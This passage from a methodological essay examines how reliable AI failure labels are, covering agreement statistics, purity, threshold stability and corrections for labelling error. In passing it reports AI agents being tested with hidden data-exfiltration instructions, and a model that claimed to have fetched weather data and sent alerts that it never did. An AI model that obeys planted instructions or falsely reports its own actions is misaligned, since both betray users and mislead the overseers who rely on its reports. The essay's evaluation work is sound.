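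Some labels tend to occur together. If a robot puts an object down in the wrong place, a labeller can record both a placement error and an unmet goal for the object's position. Two labellers who notice the same mistake then agree on two labels.

### How freely labellers give labels

Single labels have the advantage that their shares add up to 100%. Readers can easily see how the failures divide, and ordinary kappa can measure agreement between two labellers. But when one category's share grows, another's has to shrink, even if the fault in the shrinking category is as common as before.

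When a run can receive several labels, each category has its own rate, which depends on how much evidence a labeller demands. In the results of Huang and colleagues, Claude Code received 84 labels over 85 runs with Opus 4.6, and 130 labels with Sonnet 4.6. Procedural incompleteness occurred in 47% of the runs with Opus and 52% of those with Sonnet, but it made up 48% of the labels for Opus and 34% of those for Sonnet. Which model has the higher rate therefore depends on the calculation, so a study has to state which one it uses.

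A label's rate also depends on how annotators' votes are combined. If two people each apply a label to 20 of 100 failures and agree on 10, the rate is 30% if one vote is enough and 10% if both must agree. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of tests for agents, accepts a human label if one annotator applied it. Its automated judge may choose at most three of twelve failure types for each run. Some of the disagreement between the humans and the judge could come from these rules alone, since accepting single votes raises the number of human labels while the cap limits the judge's.

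A reviewer can correct for annotators who are too generous or too strict. In *Repair or Resample?*, three annotators gave each failed run all the labels that applied and named one as primary. A fourth person then read the full record and could change any label. In 113 of 536 runs (21%), the final set differed from the set of every label the three annotators had given. Naming a primary label as well is a good compromise because it keeps the other labels and still gives shares that add up to 100%. However, the three annotators' kappa for the primary label was 0.62, so those shares depend on a choice that annotators did not always agree on.

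Statisticians who study causes of death have the same problem. Official figures usually assign each death to one underlying cause, but French death certificates for 2010 listed 3.4 causes on average. *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death* (Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues, 2016) splits each death among its causes. In the simplest version, each of a death's n causes gets a weight of 1/n, so every cause counts and the total still equals the number of deaths.

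The same method would count a failure with two labels as half a failure in each category. The totals would add up to 100% again, but an unnecessary label would take weight from the correct ones. The method also gives more weight to vague categories. Under equal weights, the mortality rate for "symptoms, signs, ill-defined causes" was 253% higher than under the official method, while the rate for cancers was 36% lower. A category such as "reasoning error", which fits many failures but explains few, would probably gain too. Piffaretti and colleagues also tried giving half the weight to the underlying cause, which reduces the effect but again requires choosing a main cause.

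### Figures that don't depend on the order

The most complete solution is to publish how many failures had each combination of evidence. Beesetty's published ranges imply the following division:

| Evidence found | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Collapse and Drift, nothing else | 49.2% |
| Collapse only | 26.4% |
| Drift only | 14.9% |
| Format Instability, always with another type | 0.9% |
| None of the three | 8.5% |

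Readers can use the full counts of combinations to work out the result of testing the categories in any order. If there are too many categories for a full table, a researcher can instead give two figures for each one: the share of failures with any evidence for it and the share with evidence for nothing else. Where a study also uses single labels, a useful third figure is the share with any evidence divided by the published share. *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes* uses a ratio of this kind to find diseases that contribute to many deaths but are seldom recorded as the underlying cause. When Collapse is tested first, the ratio is exactly 1 for Collapse and 4.3 for Drift (64.7% divided by about 15%), so the published label would leave out more than three quarters of the cases with evidence of Drift.

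Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse was the dominant failure and reported only how often there was evidence for it, which ranged from 50.0% to 90.2% of each model's failures. In the per-model results, evidence for Collapse was also more common than evidence for Drift in eleven of the twelve models. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 50.0% for Collapse and 77.4% for Drift. This comparison doesn't depend on the order in which the categories are applied, but it does rely on the original labelling prompt, whose Collapse labels native speakers did not reproduce.

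Researchers can also count behaviour directly, without choosing between labels. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* does this for the most heavily compressed models, where the labels are least certain. In 37 of its 64 failures, the larger Bielik model gave a final answer at the first step without calling any tool, and in 36 of those it reported weather it had not looked up or an alert it had not sent. The smaller Bielik model typically failed after four steps. This difference between the models does not depend on which rule the labelling program tries first.

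## What values are good enough

No single value of agreement, purity or overlap makes a failure label good enough for every use. Statisticians and social scientists have proposed cut-offs for kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the Jaccard index, and researchers often quote them for failure labels. But these cut-offs were meant for other problems, and a labeller that meets them can still find a difference between two models when there is none.

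### Where the conventional cut-offs come from

Landis and Koch published bands for interpreting kappa in 1977, and Mary McHugh proposed stricter ones in 2012. Klaus Krippendorff set standards for alpha, and Christian Hennig gave guidance on Jaccard values for clusters.

| Proposed by | Measure | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect |
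| McHugh | Kappa | Below 0.60 inadequate, 0.60 to 0.79 moderate, 0.80 and above strong |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | At least 0.80 for firm conclusions, at least 0.667 for tentative ones |
| Hennig | Average Jaccard index of a cluster | Below 0.60 not to be trusted, 0.60 to 0.75 a pattern with doubtful membership, 0.75 and above stable, 0.85 and above highly stable |

Landis and Koch called the divisions between their bands arbitrary and offered the bands as benchmarks for discussing one example, neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis. The bands don't reflect how much harm a wrong label does. An overall figure in a high band can also hide poor agreement on one category. For example, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which sorts responses to AI incidents, uses the bands to describe two annotators' agreement as substantial and a language model's agreement with each annotator as almost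 perfect. But for the subcategory "Conflict of Interest Protections", agreement was only 0.17 between the annotators and 0.21 between the model and one of them.

McHugh wrote for health research, where a wrong reading can harm a patient, and considered the older kappa bands too lenient. McHugh also squared kappa to estimate the share of data that is reliable, which turns 0.60 into 36%. That conversion is misleading for failure labels, because a kappa of 0.60 means that each labeller is correct about 89% of the time if the two err independently and both answers are equally common.

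Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, applied McHugh's kappa threshold of 0.60 to three language models that judged a chatbot's medical advice. No pair of models reached it, and the average kappa was 0.118. One pair agreed on 97.58% of answers about whether the chatbot had recommended tests or a specialist, but its kappa was 0.000 because both models almost always answered "no".

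Krippendorff's standards are the closest fit for failure labelling because they come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. He also advised researchers to choose a standard according to how much harm a wrong conclusion could do, so his two numbers are best treated as defaults for when nobody has assessed that harm.

Hennig's guidance carries over least well. *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (Masoero, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) describes the calculation behind it. A researcher alters or resamples the data many times, clusters each new version, and records the highest Jaccard index between the original cluster and any of the new ones. The average of these maximums measures the cluster's stability. But a failure category keeps its name when a threshold moves, so the researcher compares it only with the new category of the same name instead of searching for the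 best match. The result also depends on how far the threshold moves.

If a category stays the same size after a change, a Jaccard index of 0.60 means that it kept 75% of its members, 0.75 means that it kept 86%, and 0.85 means that it kept 92%.

Chance is a more relevant baseline than a borrowed cut-off. *HACK* (2025) looks for hallucinations that a model produces with high certainty, and compares the sets found under different prompts. These sets overlapped more than random subsets of the same size, drawn 10,000 times from the hallucinations. This is good evidence that the category isn't pure noise, but an overlap can exceed chance and still be too low to support a claim about any particular question.

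Within-question purity appears to have no accepted cut-off. A universal cut-off for raw purity would make little sense, because a scheme with one dominant label scores highly by chance. A researcher can instead choose a cut-off based on the intended claim. For example, suppose the claim is that at least 80% of a question's failures carry a given label, and the researcher tests it with the lower limit of the Wilson interval. In a sample of 16 failures, all 16 would have to carry that label.

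### One study with all three measures

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports high expert agreement, purity and threshold overlap for the same label, "overthinking". All three figures are weaker evidence than their high values suggest.

Liu had Llama-3.1-8B answer 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each. A rule labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens (words or fragments of words) and at least six of the ten answers to that question were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted most of the other failures into "knowledge deficit", for false medical facts, and "reasoning chain break", for bad logic applied to mostly correct facts. Two fourth-year clinical students then labelled 500 failures without seeing the automated labels.

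| Label | Agreement between students and automated label | Within-question purity |
|---|---|---|
| Overthinking | 94% | 100% |
| Knowledge deficit | 82% | 78% |
| Reasoning chain break | 71% | 87% |

The definition of overthinking nearly guarantees its perfect purity. The rule is based on all ten answers to a question and gives the same label to every wrong answer that is long enough, as more than 99% of them were. Any label that depends only on the question, such as its first letter, would also have a purity of 100%.

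The threshold test is more informative. Liu varied the required share of right answers from 50% to 70% and the minimum length from 100 to 300 tokens. The Jaccard index between the original category and each new version stayed at 0.81 or above. Raising the required share to 70% removes about 16% of the overthinking questions, those with exactly six right answers, so the index counted by question is about 0.84.

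Counting failures instead of questions lowers the index to about 0.70. Each removed question has four wrong answers, while overthinking questions average about 2.2, judging by the model's 78.3% accuracy on them. The removed questions therefore account for about 30% of the labelled failures. The test also reuses the original ten answers. A question that the model gets right 60% of the time would qualify in only 63% of new sets of ten answers.

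The students' 94% agreement is harder to interpret. They saw the question, the correct answer and one wrong response, but the label depends on how often the model was right in its other runs. A program can count those runs exactly, so an expert would be more useful for judging whether the name "overthinking" fits. Liu uses it only for the pattern of right and wrong answers and makes no claim about the cause. Since the length condition excludes almost nothing, the category amounts to wrong answers on questions the model usually gets right.

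The other two labels have fairly high purity, but labellers agree poorly on them. When Claude Opus 4.6 relabelled 500 failures, its kappa with Haiku was only 0.30. In a smaller comparison, two stronger models each changed about 56% of Haiku's "reasoning chain break" labels to "knowledge deficit". Liu attributes the low kappa to an unclear boundary between the categories, and sensibly bases the main claims on overthinking alone.

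### Why researchers should fix a bar in advance

A researcher who chooses a standard after seeing the result can usually find one that the result meets. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), which checks bibliography entries written by AI agents, reports a kappa of 0.67 between a language model and a person. This is below the 0.70 standard used in the study, but it counts as substantial agreement on Landis and Koch's scale and is above McHugh's minimum.

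Researchers can adjust more than the bar to suit a result. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of 37 labelling tasks from published social science in which a few rewordings of the prompt were enough to make any result statistically significant. It is therefore worth fixing the prompt, the sample and the method of analysis in advance too.

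*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), which sorts cases where a model's output broke a required format, put its protocol and sample on record before the final labelling began. The annotator agreed with the labelling program on 34 of 40 outputs in one category, 23 of 30 in another, and only 12 of 30 in the category for broken length limits. The benefit of fixing the sample early was that nobody could replace it after seeing the low agreement on length limits.

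Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) work for the company whose search service they tested in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, so they had an obvious incentive to be flexible. They had an AI agent answer 179 biomedical questions, once with ordinary web search and once with Redpine's service added. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each answer stated the required facts, contradicted them or left them out. Three experts checked a sample of these verdicts.

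Before the experts began, Dorm and Vesterbacka decided that they would call the judge adequate only if agreement between the experts met Krippendorff's standards. Alpha had to reach 0.80 on whether an answer stated a fact and 0.667 on the three-way verdict. The experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49, so Dorm and Vesterbacka drew no conclusion about whether the judge was adequate.

Other figures from the same check could have supported a favourable verdict. Sonnet 5 agreed with the majority of experts on 90% of the facts that had a majority. Its average kappa with an individual expert was 0.59, compared with 0.48 between experts. It also passed a test of whether it agreed with each expert about as well as the other experts did, but Dorm and Vesterbacka point out that this test gets easier to pass as the experts disagree more.

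The bar was useful here because it prevented a claim that the expert labels could not support, but it did not settle whether Redpine's service helps. To estimate that, Dorm and Vesterbacka compared the two sets of answers and used the expert labels to correct the judge's estimate. The judge estimated that the service added 10.0 percentage points to the share of required facts stated in the answers. The corrected estimate was 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0. The expert labels therefore also suggest a gain, but its size is very uncertain.

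### Why one bar doesn't suit every claim

A fixed minimum kappa can be impossible to reach when experts disagree. If experts have a kappa of 0.48 with each other, then under a simple model of independent errors, even a perfect judge would score about 0.69 against each of them. Requiring 0.80 against a single expert would therefore reject every judge, including a perfect one. Xu and colleagues warn that pushing a model past such a limit can teach it the labelers' particular biases.

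A study's main conclusion may also hold when its kappa falls below the bar. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* used text matching, without a language model, to settle 94.1% of the bibliography fields. The tested agents' models ranked the same on those fields alone, which supports the ranking better than a slightly higher kappa would have. The low kappa still matters for claims about types of error. The language model assigned one of its three labels to 158 of the 521 checked fields, while the human checker assigned it to 112.

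Which labelling errors matter therefore depends on the claim. Suppose 20% of each of two models' failures involve invented tool output. A labeller catches 85% of these cases for both models, but wrongly flags 10% of model A's other failures and 20% of model B's. This could happen if the labeller tends to misread model B's writing style.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 20% | 20% |
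| Reported share | 25% | 33% |
| Agreement with the truth | 89% | 81% |
| Kappa with the truth | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Flagged failures that are true cases | 68% | 52% |

For model A, the reported share is 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.25. The same calculation for model B gives 0.33. Model B therefore appears to invent tool output more often, although the true shares are equal. If experts checked a sample with equal numbers of failures from both models, agreement would be 85% and kappa would be 0.60, and neither figure would show that the 8-point gap is false.

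A mediocre labeller would be good enough to rank two models if its error rates were the same for both. For example, a labeller that catches 85% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others shrinks any true gap between the models by a quarter, so a gap of 20 points would appear as 15.

Labels can agree with the truth equally often for two models but have different rates of missed cases and false flags. Suppose agreement is 90% and the true share of failures is 20% for both models. If all the errors are missed cases for model A and false flags for model B, the reported shares are 10% for A and 30% for B, a threefold difference. Kappa is 0.62 for A and 0.74 for B, both "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale.

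If 96% of labels agree with the truth, the reported share can be wrong by at most 4 points, whatever the kinds of error. A gap between two models can be wrong by at most the sum of their error rates. To rule out labelling error as the whole explanation for an 8-point gap, the two error rates must add up to less than 8%, which holds if agreement exceeds 96% for each model. Showing 96% agreement with the Wilson interval takes 93 matches out of 93 for each model. This bar is strict, and a researcher who measures false flags and missed cases separately can often accept lower agreement.

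*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) also judges labels by the size of the difference to be detected. It classifies models' responses to users who disagree with them. Over five repeats of each scenario, average label stability ranged from 88.6% to 96.7% for three small models, and the paper describes the remaining variation as small relative to the differences between models. The comparison is sensible, but it wouldn't reveal whether a labeller consistently misread one model's style.

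### Are weak labels safe to use in totals?

Researchers with weak labels often use them only for totals. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), a set of rules sorted failures into seven types, and three language models relabelled 150 of them. The rules matched the models' majority label in 77% of the comparable cases. That figure excludes 45 failures in two types that the models could not identify from the information they had. The study therefore compares overall distributions and doesn't interpret individual failures. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* takes the same position.

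Random errors partly cancel in totals because false flags offset some of the missed cases, but a systematic bias doesn't shrink as more failures are counted. In the example above, the reported shares would still be 25% and 33% after a million failures, and the false gap would be highly statistically significant.

This problem occurred in the medical-advice study by Liu and colleagues, where two language models judged the same answers to patients' questions written in different styles. The chatbot recommended a medical visit more often when the question was short on detail according to one model's judgments, and less often according to the other's. Both results were statistically significant, so collecting more answers would not have resolved the contradiction.

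### Correcting a reported share

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in disease screening. It works for failure labels too:

true share = (reported share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

The catch rate is the share of true cases that the labeller flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of other failures that it flags. The formula gives (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.20 for model A and (0.33 − 0.20) / (0.85 − 0.20) = 0.20 for model B, which removes the false gap between them.

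The correction needs separate error rates for each model. If a researcher used the average false-flag rate of 15% for both, the corrected shares would be 14% and 26%. The false gap would grow from 8 points to 11, so using the average would be worse than leaving the shares uncorrected.

Estimating the error rates also adds uncertainty. Suppose a researcher estimates each model's rates from 100 true cases and 100 other failures that an expert has identified. The corrected share would be uncertain by about ±6.5 points for model A and ±10 points for model B. The difference between the two shares would be uncertain by about ±12 points, before counting the sampling error in the reported shares. This uncertainty grows as the catch rate gets closer to the false-flag rate. If the two rates are equal, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

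The formula can also return impossible values. If a labeller with model A's error rates reports a share of 8%, the corrected share is −3%, which is usually reported as zero with an interval. More seriously, the formula treats the expert's labels as the truth, which is hard to justify when experts agree as little as Redpine's did. The error rates must also hold for the failures the expert did not check.

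A scheme with many categories needs a full table of which labels the labeller confuses with which others. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) uses such tables to test whether remedies work best on the failures they are meant for. An author checked a sample of the labels. For those based on evidence in the transcript, agreement on the exact cause had a kappa of only 0.33. The study then redrew every label 2,000 times according to the observed pattern of confusion and each time recalculated the benefit of matching remedies to causes.

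The benefit rose slightly for one type of failure, from 9.6 to 9.9 points, but fell for another from 64.5 to 34.8 points, with an interval from 22.8 to 46.9. Both benefits stayed positive in every redraw, so the labels were good enough to support the direction of both effects. However, the original estimate of the second effect looks much too large.

### High scores from uninformative labels

A scheme that labels every failure "reasoning error" has a purity of 1. It also has a Jaccard index of 1, because moving a threshold doesn't change any labels. But its labels don't distinguish one failure from another.

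Labels can be completely uniform and still wrong. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) includes tests of whether AI agents would carry out a hidden instruction to send data out of a protected environment. In one group of 30 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language-model judge labelled every run a successful attack, but the environment's records showed that the agent never used the network. The agent had described the malicious script in each run without running it, and the judge had no execution records to check.

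A fixed rule can be just as repeatable and still misleading. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied English test questions that language models wrote for schools. A keyword rule sorted the rejected questions by searching an automated evaluator's feedback for certain words. When another language model labeled 450 of the rejected questions from the same feedback, its kappa with the rule was 0.27.

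The rule assigned "distractor quality", meaning a fault in the wrong answer options, to 90.7% of the rejected multiple-choice questions, while the independent labeller assigned it to 22.0%. Any mention of the answer options triggered the rule, and feedback on a multiple-choice question nearly always mentions them, whatever the actual fault. If the independent labeller was right, the rule wrongly flagged at least 88% of the rejected multiple-choice questions without this fault. The rule assigned the label to multiple-choice questions more often than to fill-in-the-blank questions, by 81 percentage points, whereas the independent labeller assigned it to them less often, by 7 points.

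Another comparison from the same rule held up when checked against an independent labeller. Under the rule, 36.0% of rejected fill-in-the-blank questions had the wrong difficulty, compared with 17.3% of multiple-choice questions. The independent labeller's figures were 36.7% and 12.7%. Chen and colleagues kept this finding and withdrew others. The overall kappa of 0.27 correctly indicates a problem, but it isn't enough to decide which findings to keep. The independent labeller was also a model and read only the feedback, so its labels are useful for comparison but not definitive.

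*FailureScope* also shows that groups of failures can be stable even when their labels are not. Saban grouped tasks by which models failed them, then regrouped them 50 times using resampled tasks. The adjusted Rand index, which measures how far two groupings agree beyond chance, averaged 0.99. GPT-5.4 then gave each group a failure type based on a few examples. When the smaller GPT-5.4-nano labelled an earlier set of 15 groups from the same examples, it chose the same type as GPT-5.4 for 11 of them (73.3%), with a kappa of only 0.25.

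In all four disagreements, GPT-5.4 chose "reasoning failure" and the smaller model chose "knowledge gap". Together with the kappa, this implies that one of the models gave 14 of the 15 groups the same type. If that model had given all 15 groups that type, it would still have agreed with the other model on 10 groups, only one fewer than the observed 11.

Saban argues that the groups are useful whatever their names, because choosing test tasks from each group helps reveal a new model's weaknesses with few tests. That is reasonable for choosing tasks, but a developer deciding whether to add knowledge or improve reasoning needs the names to be right, and the evidence that they are is weak.

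### Which checks each claim needs

Claims about individual failures need a much lower false-flag rate than claims about totals. In the earlier example, only 68% of the flagged failures for model A were true cases. To raise that to 90%, the labeller could wrongly flag at most about 2.4% of the other failures. If the failure type made up 5% of failures instead of 20%, the limit would be about 0.5%.

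A total can be accurate even when some individual labels are wrong, as long as the errors balance. For model A, the missed cases equal 3% of all failures, so the reported share would be exactly right if false flags also equaled 3% of all failures.

| Claim | Check against experts | Check on repeated runs | Check on definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate for one model: "20% of its failures involve invented tool output" | Measure false flags and missed cases, correct the rate and give an interval | Include fresh runs in the interval; purity isn't needed | Report the rate at every cut-off or prompt that a reasonable researcher might choose |
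| A comparison of models: "B does this more often than A" | Measure both kinds of error separately for each model; the gap must exceed what they could produce | Check that the gap exceeds the variation between fresh runs; purity isn't needed | Check that the order of the models stays the same under each reasonable definition |
| A label for each question: "this question produces stubborn errors" | Check the labels of single runs, or the scoring of answers if a rule counts them | Report chance-corrected purity for labels of single runs, how often the failure recurs, and the category Jaccard between fresh sets of runs | Report the category Jaccard for each reasonable cut-off |
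| A cause for each failure: "this run failed because the agent invented a result" | Measure the share of labels in each category that experts confirm, and allow several causes | Remove the suspected cause and see whether the run then succeeds; purity isn't needed | Check that the label doesn't depend on the order in which the scheme tests its categories |
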